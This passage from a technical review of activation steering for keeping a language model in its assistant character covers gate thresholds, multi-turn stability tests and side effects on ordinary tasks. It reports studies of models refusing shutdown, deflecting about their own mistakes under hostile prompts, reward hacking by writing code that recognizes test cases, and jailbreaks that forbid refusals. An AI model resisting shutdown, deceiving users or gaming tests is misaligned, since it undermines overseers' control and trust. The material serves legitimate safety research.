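After the detector fires, Davaripour's procedure checks which answer the model prefers, tries up to five steering strengths, and keeps the weakest one that changes a refusal to shut down into acceptance. If no strength passes the checks, it keeps the original answer. None of the eight false alarms changed the model's decision, but the procedure changed the answer in only 2 of the 96 held-out shutdown scenarios, and in each only for one ordering of the options. The method also needs a question with two fixed answers, which an open conversation doesn't provide.

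The harm from a false alarm depends on the correction it triggers. In the bell-curve example for additive steering, a push of 2.6s was needed to bring most drifted tokens up to a threshold one standard deviation, s, below the ordinary average. A gate with 5 percent false alarms would apply that push to one normal turn in 20, an average of 0.13s over all normal turns. A cap at the same threshold with no gate would add only 0.08s on average. The gated push changes 5 percent of normal turns heavily and leaves the rest untouched, while the cap makes small changes to nearly all of them. Putting the cap behind the same gate would reduce the average to 0.004s, but the cap would no longer protect drifted turns that the gate misses.

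False alarms also add up over a conversation. If each normal turn independently has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a 15-turn conversation has a 54 percent chance of at least one. A gate that stays on for the rest of the conversation once triggered would therefore steer more than half of such conversations, even if none had drifted.

The best threshold also depends on how rare drift is. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 70 percent of drifted turns but fires on only 0.5 percent of normal ones. On a test set with equal numbers of drifted and normal turns, the looser threshold has an F1 of 0.92 and the stricter one 0.82, so a search that maximizes F1 picks the looser one. With 20 drifted turns in 1,000, the looser threshold has an F1 of 0.41 and the stricter one 0.72, so the stricter one is clearly better. A search like the one in CAST should therefore use the proportion of drift that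 the developer expects in real conversations.

### Why thresholds shift between datasets

A gate can also fail because new text scores differently from the text used to set its threshold. *AlphaSteer* tested CAST on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, and found that accuracy fell to 0 percent in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the mathematics prompts had condition values on the harmful side of the threshold, so the gate fired and the model refused to answer them.

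The condition vector came from safe and unsafe prompts, and the threshold separated those two groups. Mathematics problems are a third kind of text, and the training data did not determine which side of the threshold they would fall on. A drift gate trained on therapy-like and coding conversations could have the same problem when a user asks for a sonnet. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* also cautions, in its appendix on CAST's hyperparameters, that the method is highly sensitive to them, which suggests that a threshold tolerates only small shifts in the type of text.

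Herbster and colleagues found a milder case with a token gate. On Llama, tokens from neutral prompts, such as general-knowledge questions, projected near or below the boundary between honest and dishonest replies, even though they had nothing to do with honesty. The target rule moved those below the boundary all the way to the honest range, which reduced the model's general ability. The mirror rule moved them only slightly and preserved general ability better. A correction that grows from zero at the threshold therefore does less harm when the threshold is slightly wrong.

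Researchers usually evaluate detectors with AUROC, which can hide these shifts because it depends only on the order of the scores. Bajwa and Poesio used it because no threshold is comparable between detection methods or between familiar and unfamiliar data. If every score in a new dataset were 3 points lower, the AUROC would stay the same, but a gate with a fixed threshold might fire on every turn. This could happen to a cap or gate on the Assistant Axis, since Yoo and colleagues found that the assistant's normal position moved from one language to another.

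A developer can instead set the threshold from a chosen false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1 percent, the developer would score each turn in a sample of normal conversations from the product and put the threshold where the gate fires on one turn in 100. About 2,500 independent turns are enough to estimate a rate of 1 percent to within roughly 0.4 percentage points. Each language and each kind of text, such as mathematics or fiction, needs its own check, because a gate with a 1 percent rate overall could still fire on nearly every poem. The developer then needs a separate set of drifted conversations to measure the share of drifted turns that the gate catches, which may be too low for the gate to be useful.

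## Testing whether the character holds over many turns

A correction that works on a single reply can still fail over a conversation. It may fade as the user keeps pushing, or its side effects may build up because the model reads its own steered replies before writing the next one. Three studies from 2026 used additive and triggered steering in conversations of 5 to 20 turns, steering models toward honesty, compassion, a topic or a value. None used the Assistant Axis or tested the cap, so they bear only indirectly on the assistant character.

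### Honesty and compassion under a hostile system prompt

Herbster and colleagues compared additive steering with their target and mirror rules on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They used a system prompt to tell each model to misbehave, rather than waiting for it to drift, and measured how much of the prompt's effect each method reversed.

Each honesty scenario gives the model a role and tells it about a mistake it made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. An affected user then asks about the mistake. The honest and dishonest prompts differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect, and a reply that leaves out the mistake counts as dishonest. In the compassion scenarios, people in emotional difficulty write to a model whose prompt makes it dismissive. A judge model, GPT-oss-120B, scored every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence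 (whether the text is fluent, grammatical and well organized).

The hostile prompt allows a clear comparison, because the same model with a good prompt shows how high the score could go. But it only approximates drift, because it applies explicit pressure from one place in the transcript, at full strength from the first turn, whereas drift in therapy-like conversations depends on what the user says along the way.

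Herbster and colleagues chose a layer and strength for each method by testing every layer and a range of strengths on single replies. They kept the setting with the highest trait score among those that retained at least 90 percent of the well-prompted model's coherence. The trait scores at these settings were as follows.

| Condition | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
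|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 81 | 94 | 83 |
| Hostile prompt, no steering | 24 | 25 | 31 | 20 |
| Hostile prompt, additive | 75 | 78 | 80 | 71 |
| Hostile prompt, target rule | 77 | 75 | 66 | 77 |
| Hostile prompt, mirror rule | 62 | 71 | 54 | 78 |

On single replies, all three methods recovered most of the lost compassion. Honesty was harder to recover, especially for the mirror rule, which closed 55 percent of the gap in Llama and 37 percent in Qwen. Additive steering, the simplest method, did better, closing 74 percent in Llama and 78 percent in Qwen.

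The chosen strengths are large. For honesty in Llama, additive steering moved every token by four times the distance between the average honest and the average dishonest reply. The target rule moved each token that fell below the boundary to a point 36 standard deviations above the average honest reply. This standard deviation is for whole-reply averages, which vary less than single tokens. The mirror rule, at α = 4, added eight times a token's shortfall. In the three-token example with a boundary of 8, it would turn 12, 7 and 2 into 12, 15 and 50. The search began at α = 1, twice the value that matches the cap, so these experiments give little information about a correction that stops at the threshold.

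Much of the gain came from steering the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens the model wrote, honesty in Llama reached 38 to 42 instead of 62 to 77. Steering the system prompt's tokens probably weakens the hostile instruction before the model acts on it. This supports the earlier worry that capping only the model's own tokens would reduce protection, at least if user messages cause drift the way this prompt caused dishonesty.

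### The same settings over five and ten turns

For the multi-turn test, two copies of the same model talked to each other. One played the assistant, with the hostile prompt and steering at every token, and the other played the user, with no steering. In 20 honesty conversations, the assistant was responsible for a failure with several parts, and the user asked about one part in each of five turns, pressing further whenever the assistant minimized or left something out. Some failures were everyday incidents, such as publishing a live access key, and others came from scandals such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating. In 40 compassion conversations, an overwhelmed person looked for support over ten turns.

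In Llama, all three methods restored both traits across the turns. In Qwen, they kept the traits steadier than in the unsteered model. The models repeated themselves more under some methods than others, and Herbster and colleagues measured this in two ways. The sentence reuse rate is the share of a reply's sentences that closely match a sentence from an earlier turn, meaning that the cosine similarity between their embeddings is above 0.8. The other measure is the share of a reply's distinct four-word runs that already occurred in an earlier turn. "I am here for you today", for example, contains three such runs. Both numbers rise in any long conversation because there is more earlier text to match, so they are only meaningful when compared with the unsteered model's numbers.

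The model repeated itself most under additive steering, less under the target rule and least under the mirror rule. In the honesty conversations, repetition under the mirror rule stayed close to the well-prompted model's. In the compassion conversations, replies under additive steering became less coherent over the ten turns, and repetition within single replies rose from about 4 percent to about 18 percent by turn 9. That repetition rose modestly under the target rule and stayed flat under the mirror rule.

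Additive steering also kept the projection far above the normal range on every turn. Under the other two rules, the projection stayed much lower and moved toward the level of the well-prompted model. A plausible reason is that the transcript fills up with kind or honest replies, so fewer new tokens fall below the boundary and need correcting. That would fit the earlier suggestion that correcting one reply improves later ones.

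### What the settings cost on other tasks

Herbster and colleagues also ran general benchmarks at these settings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, Llama scored 82.2 without steering.

| Method | MMLU while steering for honesty | MMLU while steering for compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | about 69 | about 75 |
| Target rule | 65.8 | 78.3 |
| Mirror rule | 78.9 | 82.1 |

The target rule did worse than additive steering under honesty because Llama's boundary was misplaced, which left many neutral tokens, including those of exam questions, on or near the dishonest side. Even at eight times the shortfall, the mirror rule moved such tokens only a little. In Qwen, the same target rule lost at most about 0.6 points under honesty, which suggests that the problem is where Llama's boundary happened to fall. The boundary was set using only replies about admitting a mistake, so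 adding neutral text to that data would be an obvious thing to try.

No method made Llama much more honest without a large drop in its exam score. The mirror rule brought the honesty score to 62 and lowered the exam score by about 3 points, while the target rule brought honesty to 77 and lowered the exam score by 16.

Herbster and colleagues had developed the rules on honesty and compassion, so they added a third test in which the hostile prompt told the model to insult people. In Llama, the score for non-toxic replies rose from 19.6 to 85.0 with additive steering, 83.1 with the target rule and 79.0 with the mirror rule. The well-prompted model scored 89.2. They then had a judge compare steered and unsteered answers to ordinary instructions, where a win rate of 50 percent means no loss. The target and mirror rules stayed between 44 and 53 percent at every strength. Additive steering won 37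 percent of comparisons at a strength of 1 and 6 percent at 3, the strength that had restored the trait. The two measurements used slightly different layers (26 and 29), but a gap this large probably doesn't depend on that.

In *Among Us*, a game in which two hidden impostors lie to the other players, steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49 percent to 95 percent with the target rule and 80 percent with the mirror rule. Herbster and colleagues attribute the rise to honesty rather than worse play, because neither rule measurably reduces the model's ability. But the target rule had lowered the same model's exam score by 16 points with the same honesty vector, so 80 percent is the safer estimate of the effect of honesty alone.

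### How a steered reply reaches the next turn

Repetition can build up over a conversation partly because steered replies stay in the context, and language models tend to continue patterns they find there. If steering makes a reply end with a stock phrase, the phrase becomes a little more likely in the next reply, and more likely still after it appears again.

The other channel is stored activations. At each layer, the model turns every token's activation into two vectors, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, it uses the earlier tokens' keys to determine how much of each value to read. Recomputing these vectors for the whole transcript at every step would be slow, so the software stores them in the KV cache. If the code shifts a token's activation after layer 21, the token's keys and values from layer 22 onward contain the shift. A program that keeps its cache between turns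 therefore still uses the shifts from turn 1 at turn 20.

When the code steers a single layer and only generated tokens, the share of the context that carries a shift grows over the conversation. During the first reply, a new token attends mostly to the user's message, which is unshifted. Twenty turns later, it attends mostly to the model's own shifted replies and then receives a shift of its own, so a strength that suited the first reply may be too high. The shift does not accumulate at the steered layer itself, because that layer and the ones before it compute their keys and values before the code adds anything.

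Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran a 20-turn test in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, keeping the cache throughout. They steered Qwen3-8B at layer 21 toward five topics, such as islands or negative criticism of art, with six opening prompts per topic, so each method had 30 conversations. Replies were at most 300 tokens. After the opening prompt, the user sent the same 19 follow-ups in every conversation. The follow-ups referred to the subject without naming it, so the model had to rely on the transcript. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the topic and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on both.

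The table gives percentages of replies, averaged over the first three turns and then over the last three.

| Method | On topic | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 to 2 | 100 to 100 | 2 to 2 |
| System prompt naming the topic | 91 to 71 | 100 to 100 | 91 to 71 |
| Additive, difference of averages | 51 to 50 | 65 to 13 | 36 to 10 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 to 59 | 83 to 76 | 52 to 37 |
| Additive, filtered vector | 95 to 98 | 98 to 83 | 93 to 80 |

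Ordinary additive steering kept the topic in about half of the replies, but fluency collapsed, which Xenos and colleagues attribute to repetition loops. With the system prompt, the replies were perfectly fluent but drifted off the topic. Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts each coordinate so that ordinary activations resemble on-topic ones, lost some fluency and also drifted off the topic somewhat.

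Two choices in the design probably made the loops worse. First, the model always picked its most probable next token, with no penalty for repetition, so nothing could break a loop once it had started. Herbster and colleagues instead let the model choose tokens partly at random. Second, Xenos and colleagues tuned every method on the opening turn alone. A third of the additive replies in the first three turns were already not fluent, so the steering strength was near its limit from the start. Weaker steering might have kept replies fluent for longer, with less of the topic in each one.

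The last row is Xenos and colleagues' own method, which also adds one vector at one layer. It takes the difference between the average activation for the target topic and the average over all topics, then keeps only the part of this vector along which activations for the target topic vary more than those for the other topics. This should remove incidental features of the example texts. To check this, they drew about 90 percent of their examples from a single subject area. The unfiltered vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction of that subject area and lost 46 percent of its score, while the filtered one had a cosine of 0.07 and lost 12 percent.

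The Assistant Axis is also an unfiltered difference of averages, so part of additive steering's apparent weakness may come from the vector rather than the method. The filtered vector's lead over the system prompt at the end, 80 to 71, is weaker evidence. Even if all 90 replies behind each figure were independent, the 9-point difference would have a standard error of about 6 points.

A developer could separate the two channels by running each conversation twice, once keeping the cache and once discarding it after every turn. In the second run, the model rereads its earlier replies without steering, so only the words carry over. If loops appear only in the first run, the stored activations cause them.

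If a gate fires at turn 8 after three drifted replies, the cached keys and values from those replies stay uncorrected, and the model still uses them to write the new reply. Corrections made at turn 8 also remain in the cache after the gate switches off. To correct the whole context, the system has to discard the cache and reprocess the transcript with steering, which takes longer as the transcript grows. A cap that acts on every token from the first turn doesn't have this problem.

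### Why the whole trajectory matters

A test that reduces each conversation to one number can miss both kinds of failure. Here are three invented conversations of six replies, with a threshold of 8.

| Projection of each reply | Average | Last reply | Replies below 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 14, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 12, 9, 6, 6, 9, 12 | 9 | 12 | 2 |

The average does not distinguish the three conversations. The last reply shows the problem in the second but makes the third look best, even though the model spent two turns out of character there.

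Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) found conversations like these in real data when they steered models toward values in *Model vs. User*. They used two pairs of values in which either value can be reasonable: self-direction against security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. In one scenario, a user wonders whether to leave a stable job for a freer but riskier one. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, played the user over ten turns and pushed toward one of the two values, while the researchers steered the assistant toward the same value or the opposite one.

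The experiment tested four methods on Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B: using a system prompt, adding reminders whenever a judge model detected drift, adding a fixed vector, and scaling that vector by the current projection. Each combination ran with five random seeds in five scenarios per pair of values.

A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, estimated how strongly each reply expressed each of the two competing values. The score was the difference between the two estimates, in standard deviations. The probe read activations from running the finished transcript through the model again without steering, so the added vector could not raise the score directly.

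The effect faded when a system prompt told Qwen to favor self-direction while the user argued for security. The score fell from 2.10 at the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second, and stayed there. The average over ten turns was still positive, which would count as a success, but the first turn alone contributed 0.21 to an average of at most 0.6. With the same method and scenarios, the score also fell in Llama 70B, from 1.13 to 0.40, but held between 0.55 and 0.83 in Llama 8B.

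Comparing only the first and last turns can also mislead. When both the steering and the user pushed Llama 8B toward power, all four methods moved it that way for three or four turns. With the system prompt, the model then reversed, and by turn 7 it was leaning toward universalism again. With the fixed vector, the score drifted back toward zero without a lasting reversal. The score's net change from first turn to last was only −0.13, about the same as if the steering had done nothing.

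The two prompt-based methods kept the text fluent. Models reverted less under the vector-based methods, but these sometimes made the text incoherent, depending on the direction of the push. When the fixed vector and the user both pushed Qwen toward security, coherence averaged 25.0 out of 100, compared with 83.5 without steering. When both pushed toward self-direction, it was 87.7. On the other pair of values, Qwen broke down when steered toward power, whereas both Llama models broke down when steered toward universalism. A strength that is safe in one direction may therefore be unsafe in the other. A small increase in strength can also make the text incoherent. When Llama 8B was steered toward security, its coherence was 90.3 at a strength of 3 and 28.5 at 4.

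Scaling the vector by the projection delayed the breakdown but did not prevent it. In the Qwen case, coherence was 46.3 instead of 25.0. The scale factor is 1/(1 + e^p), where p is the projection on the steering vector, so steering is at half strength when p is zero and approaches full strength as p falls below zero. Unlike a calibrated gate, this rule is not adjusted to where normal replies lie. If a model's ordinary text projects below zero, the rule steers nearly all of it, much as additive steering would.

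Liscio and colleagues also measured stability by calculating how much the score changed from one turn to the next. Llama 8B with the fixed vector looked most stable in the conditions where its text had collapsed. Its score changed by an average of 0.13 to 0.20 per turn, compared with 0.39 to 0.77 for the other methods in the same conditions. Looping text gets almost the same score every turn, so a flat projection curve can come from a model that is holding its character or from one that is stuck in a loop.

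One transcript shows how a collapse begins. The fixed vector pushed Llama 70B toward security while the user wanted independence. In both the third and fourth replies, the model told the user that "it may be better for you to take the alternative job". In the fifth, it repeated the words "lack of" endlessly. The probe never detected a problem, and its score for the fifth reply was 0.87, the same as for the first. A measure of sentence reuse would probably have caught the repeated advice one turn before the collapse.

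When the user and the steering pushed the model in opposite directions, the outcome matched the model's own default preference in 39 of 48 cases, whichever of the two was pushing that way. This is mildly encouraging for steering toward the assistant, which post-training has already made the model's default. But without steering, the users who cause persona drift do overcome that default. The result also depends on a moderately accurate probe, which Liscio and colleagues trained on standalone texts and did not check against human judgments of the conversations.

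### Long conversations on the Assistant Axis

The closest thing to a long test on the Assistant Axis is the coding-session study by Ding and colleagues, who steered along the published axis. They measured how far Qwen 3 32B's projection onto the axis at layer 32 had fallen in a long session compared with a fresh conversation, then added back 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times that gap at every token the model generated. The projection recovered smoothly, but the judge's score for the assistant's usual manner did not.

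The projection was guaranteed to recover, because Ding and colleagues recorded it after adding the vector. The behavior did not recover, so a restored projection may not mean a restored character. However, the score concerns wording, and the experiment covered one model and one layer. Ding and colleagues also say that it doesn't establish whether the axis is responsible for the change in manner.

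No published experiment appears to have tested additive steering, a cap and a gate along the Assistant Axis on the same long conversations. Lu and colleagues come closest, but they tested additive steering on role prompts and jailbreaks, and used only the cap in their four replayed conversations. A developer who wants to know which form holds the assistant character longest has to run the comparison.

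### A protocol for long conversations

Comparing these methods over many turns requires both replayed user messages and a live simulated user. Replaying messages keeps the input identical in every run. A simulated user can change tactics or accept advice, but the conversation then differs from run to run.

The live user should be played by a different model from the assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* recounts an argument that a model without a human partner converges on whatever manner its training reinforced most. Herbster and colleagues used two copies of one model in their experiments, and such copies could reinforce each other's habits in a way that no person would. Using two or three user models would show how much the result depends on the choice of model, and a small sample of human users would check the simulation as a whole.

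The topics should include those known to cause drift: emotional disclosure, questions about the model's inner life, and requests for a particular authorial voice. Coding help can serve as the control. Ending each drifting conversation with a few bounded tasks, such as editing a paragraph, would help show whether a gate turns steering off once the pressure to drift has gone. Some sessions should be much longer than 20 turns, since Ding and colleagues saw changes in coding sessions that short chats would not reveal. Measurements by Yoo and colleagues showed that conversations in other languages need their own thresholds.

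The test needs to compare the three forms of steering with an unsteered model and with a model given a system prompt that describes the character. In the 20-turn test, prompting beat every published steering method except the one proposed in the same paper, and it left the text fluent. Random vectors of the same size as the steering vectors are also a useful control.

Developers should tune the strength of each form of steering on complete conversations, and keep those conversations out of the final test, because settings chosen on single replies failed by turn 20. They should set all the forms to correct the same share of drifted replies before comparing the damage each one does. The model should also sample tokens as it does in the product, since always taking the most probable token makes the model more likely to repeat itself.

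Several scores are worth recording at every turn:

- the projection, measured on a second pass through the transcript without steering
- a judge's rating of the character, and separately of coherence
- the two repetition measures and the length of the reply
- the share of tokens that the cap or gate corrected

Another check is to ask the model the same questions throughout a conversation. *SPASM* (2026), which studies simulated characters, asks about a character's concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and again as it proceeds, then measures the cosine distance between the embeddings of the new and original answers. It adds up the distances over the turns to get the area under the drift curve. Like an average, this single number hides how drift varied during the conversation, so the curve should appear beside it. For an assistant, one question might be how it would describe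 its relationship with the user. The developer should ask the questions in a copy of the conversation, as Ding and colleagues did, so that they do not alter the original.

The most useful summaries of each conversation are its lowest score, the turn at which the model first left its normal range, and whether the text ever collapsed. The share of conversations with at least one failure is more useful to a developer than an average over all turns, because one bad reply to a user in crisis can matter more than nine good ones.

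That share also determines how many conversations the test needs. Suppose 20 percent of live conversations fail under one form and 10 percent under another. Detecting the difference with 80 percent probability, at the usual 5 percent significance level, takes about 200 conversations per form. Turns within a conversation depend on each other, so 200 conversations of 15 turns count as roughly 200 observations, not 3,000. Herbster and colleagues had 20 and 40 conversations per method, and Xenos and colleagues had 30. Those samples are large enough to reveal a drop from 36 to 10 percent but too small to rank two methods that both mostly work.

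## Measuring the effect on ordinary conversations

Tests over long conversations measure whether a correction keeps the model in its assistant character while a user pulls it away. But most conversations with a chat product never drift, and the correction runs during those too. A developer therefore also needs to test how the same layer, strength and threshold affect ordinary conversations.

### What ordinary behavior includes

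Ordinary behavior includes the knowledge and tasks that benchmarks cover, such as solving mathematics problems and following instructions. It also includes role-play and fiction that users request, such as playing a pirate for a child, and emotional support. When the conversation turns to the model's own nature, ordinary behavior is a measured answer that neither claims an inner life nor flatly denies the possibility.

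Role-play, emotional support and talk about the model's nature are the most exposed to persona steering, because they lie toward the non-assistant end of the axis. For role-play, this follows from how the axis is defined. Lu and colleagues found that "poet" was among the five roles least similar to the default assistant in both Gemma and Qwen, and Qwen's five also included "pirate" and "comedian". Emotional disclosure and questions about the model's inner experience were among the user messages that preceded the lowest projections. A projection does not show whether the user wanted the change, so a cap restricts a pirate persona equally whether or not the user requested it.

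*Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that affect storytelling, then steered against them one at a time. For 11 of 92 narrative features, this did more than remove poetic devices. The assistant appeared in the text as a commentator, or the characters took on its style and mannerisms. These 11 features were mostly inactive when the model was acting as the assistant, so a benchmark of ordinary tasks would show little effect from suppressing them. The experiment suppressed single features and did not push along the Assistant Axis, so it doesn't show that capping damages stories in the same way.

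### The strongest effect within a fixed loss

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) fixed the allowed performance loss first, looked for the strongest effect within that limit, and then tested the chosen setting on new data without adjusting it. Steering studies often tune a method until it works and only then report that benchmark scores held up.

Raj used Contrastive Activation Addition, a form of additive steering whose vector is the average difference between a model's activations on answers that show a behavior and on answers that show the opposite. Raj applied it to seven behaviors in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate reward, and cooperation with other AI systems. Each test question offered two answers, and the score was the probability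 the model gave to the one matching the behavior.

The selection had four steps for each model and behavior.

1. Choose the layer at which steering in both directions changes the score most, using validation questions.
2. At that layer, try four strengths in each direction.
3. For each strength, measure the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text). Take the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for each change, and keep the worst of the three.
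4. Discard every strength whose worst value is a loss larger than the limit. Of the rest, pick the one that changes the behavior score most in the intended direction. If none remains, leave the model unsteered.

In symbols, a strength α passes if

min over k of L_k(α) ≥ −ε

where L_k(α) is the lower confidence limit for benchmark k and ε is the allowed loss. Raj used limits of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Four models, seven behaviors and two directions gave 56 cases at each limit. A chosen setting held up if, on new questions, the effect was still reliably above zero and all three benchmarks were still within the limit.

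| Allowed loss | Cases in which some steering passed | Settings that held up on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The steering effect carried over well to new questions, where the average gain across all the chosen settings was 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the validation questions. The settings were less reliable at staying within the allowed benchmark loss, especially at the tightest limit, where 23 of the 24 kept their steering effect but only 9 stayed within the limit.

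Part of that failure is probably noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering changes 4 percent of a model's answers on a 1,500-question benchmark but on average corrects as many as it spoils. The true change in accuracy is zero, but its lower confidence limit would typically be about 1 point below zero, so the setting would fail about half the time on a test that allows a 1-point loss. With 6,000 questions, the lower limit would be about half a point below zero. A developer who wants to promise a loss of less than 1 point needs benchmarks of that size.

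Raj then tested the settings chosen at the 3-point limit on two tasks that had played no part in choosing them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, though the sample was only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose by 6.63 percent on average, and rose more where the push was larger relative to the activations. GSM8K accuracy probably fell because the protected benchmarks only require a model to choose between given options, while GSM8K requires a written solution. Steering acts on every token of that solution, so small disturbances can add up.

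Multiple-choice results also predicted free writing poorly. Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each reply from 0 to 4 for the target behavior, without being told which model or setting had produced it.

| Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
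| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering toward refusal did not increase refusal, and hallucination rose whichever way Raj steered. In 12 of the 288 sets of replies, all from Llama 3.1, at least one reply had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj removed those sets before the judging, so the scores leave out the most obvious failures. A persona test should count a reply that never ends as a failure.

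The study covers only additive steering, in fairly small models and single replies. Its procedure would also work for capping and triggered steering. For capping, the search would be over thresholds instead of strengths.

### Addition, cap and floor on one direction

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared addition and capping directly. Reward hacking means scoring well on a test without doing the task it is supposed to measure, for example by writing code that recognizes the test cases. Their model was Qwen3.5-27B, and they steered at layer 35 on every token of its reasoning. They write their three operations in terms of the projection p on a unit direction:

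addition: p' = p + s

cap: p' = min(p, τ)

floor: p' = max(p, τ)

Activation capping on the Assistant Axis is a floor in this vocabulary. A cap at τ on a direction is equivalent to a floor at −τ on the opposite direction. Meek and colleagues capped a direction that leads toward hacking, and also tested a floor on a direction extracted from passages in which the model cited written rules against hacking. The floor reduced hacking less than the cap did, but this reflects the choice of directions more than the choice of operation.

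The steered model attempted 30 programming tasks whose corrupted tests no honest solution could pass, and the original versions of the same tasks. Two runs of each task gave 60 runs per setting. The table shows the results for the hacking direction. Negative addition values push the model away from hacking, and a lower cap is stricter.

| Setting | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Solved the original tasks |
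|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Addition of −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Addition of −4 | 2% | 88% | 70% |
| Addition of −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Addition of −8 | 0% | 77% | 70% |

Meek and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as trading "a larger footprint for a stronger effect". A stricter cap changes more tokens and moves each of them further. An extreme cap would set every token to the same value, disturbing the model at least as widely as addition does. Capping is therefore gentle only when its threshold is outside the range of values found in ordinary text. The published threshold for the Assistant Axis is near the assistant's own average, so capping's advantage over addition may be smaller there than the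 formula suggests.

The solve rates are too noisy to rank the two operations. The 90 percent confidence intervals extend about 10 points to either side. A cap at −8 and an addition of −2 both reduced hacking to 3 percent. The model solved 77 percent of the original tasks with the cap and 72 percent with the addition, a difference of three runs out of 60.

To measure how much each setting changes the model's activations, Meek and colleagues reran five tasks per setting and recorded the average push per token, counting untouched tokens as zero. They divided each push by the natural spread of activations along its direction to make pushes along different directions comparable.

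On another kind of text, addition did at least as well as the cap. Meek and colleagues tested 309 natural-language prompts that let a model take a shortcut, and trained a separate vector for each operation. Without steering, 42 percent of replies took the shortcut and 4 percent were degenerate (broken or unusable). These rates were 18 and 8 percent with the strictest cap, and 12 and 6 percent with addition at one strength. Stronger addition cut shortcuts to 6 percent but raised degenerate replies to 11 percent. These prompts all invited the unwanted behavior, so the cap had little chance to benefit from leaving normal replies alone. Ordinary conversations would give it that chance, but the study did not include any.

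One side experiment bears on ordinary use. The model wrote short stories in which someone asks the protagonist a question, and answering honestly would put the protagonist at a disadvantage. Steering toward hacking made the protagonists lie more often, and steering away from it made them somewhat more honest. A direction extracted from programming sessions therefore changed how fictional characters behave. This matters for fiction because an author who asks for a liar should get one, and a vector that makes an assistant better behaved may also make its villains better behaved.

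### Steering that changes refusals by accident

A steering vector can also make a model more or less likely to refuse, even when its purpose is unrelated to refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured this in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models with vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, and sent them 100 harmful requests, both as written and with two simple jailbreaks. One jailbreak forbids apologies and refusals, and the other makes the model begin its answer with a set sentence.

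Depending on the vector, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Shifts were typically less than 15 points without a jailbreak, but some were larger. In Qwen2.5 14B, for example, steering toward self-awareness raised the rate from 4 to 42 percent, and adding a jailbreak raised it to 80 percent. A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect. A vector for sycophancy made models more compliant, as one might guess, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them safer.

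A steering vector's direction predicted its effect better. Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction r, which is a model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between a steering vector and r accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation in the vector's effect on harmful compliance. Compliance fell when the vector pointed along r and rose when it pointed against r. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

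The same overlap changed how the models answered harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points along r, sharply increased refusals, and the self-awareness vector reduced them.

The Assistant Axis may have a similar overlap with the refusal direction. Lu and colleagues found slightly more refusals in some models when they steered toward the assistant. They measured this on jailbreaks, where a refusal is usually welcome, but the same shift on harmless requests would make the model less helpful. If the axis has a cosine of c with the refusal direction, a push of size x along the axis moves the activation by c · x toward refusal. For example, with an invented cosine of 0.3, a push of 10 would move every token's activation by 3. Additive steering would do this in every conversation, while a cap would do it mainly where projections onto the axis are low,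 so any unneeded refusals from capping would probably appear first in role-play, emotional talk and questions about the model itself.

Li and colleagues also tried removing the overlap. With r scaled to length one, the corrected vector is

v' = v − ⟨v, r⟩ · r

This typically reduced the change in harmful compliance by only 15 to 25 percent. They suggest that refusal occupies more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the part that the correction removed. A developer who applies this fix to the Assistant Axis should repeat the jailbreak tests, because some of the axis's protection may come from the same overlap.

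### A checklist for comparing the three forms

A weak correction will always seem to have little effect on ordinary conversations, so the three methods should be compared at settings that affect the persona equally. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a steering evaluation should measure the target behavior at several strengths, the effect on behavior that should stay the same, and the general loss of capability. For persona steering, a developer can adjust the three methods until drifted conversations turn out equally well, rather than matching their projections, and then test them on ordinary conversations with the same settings.

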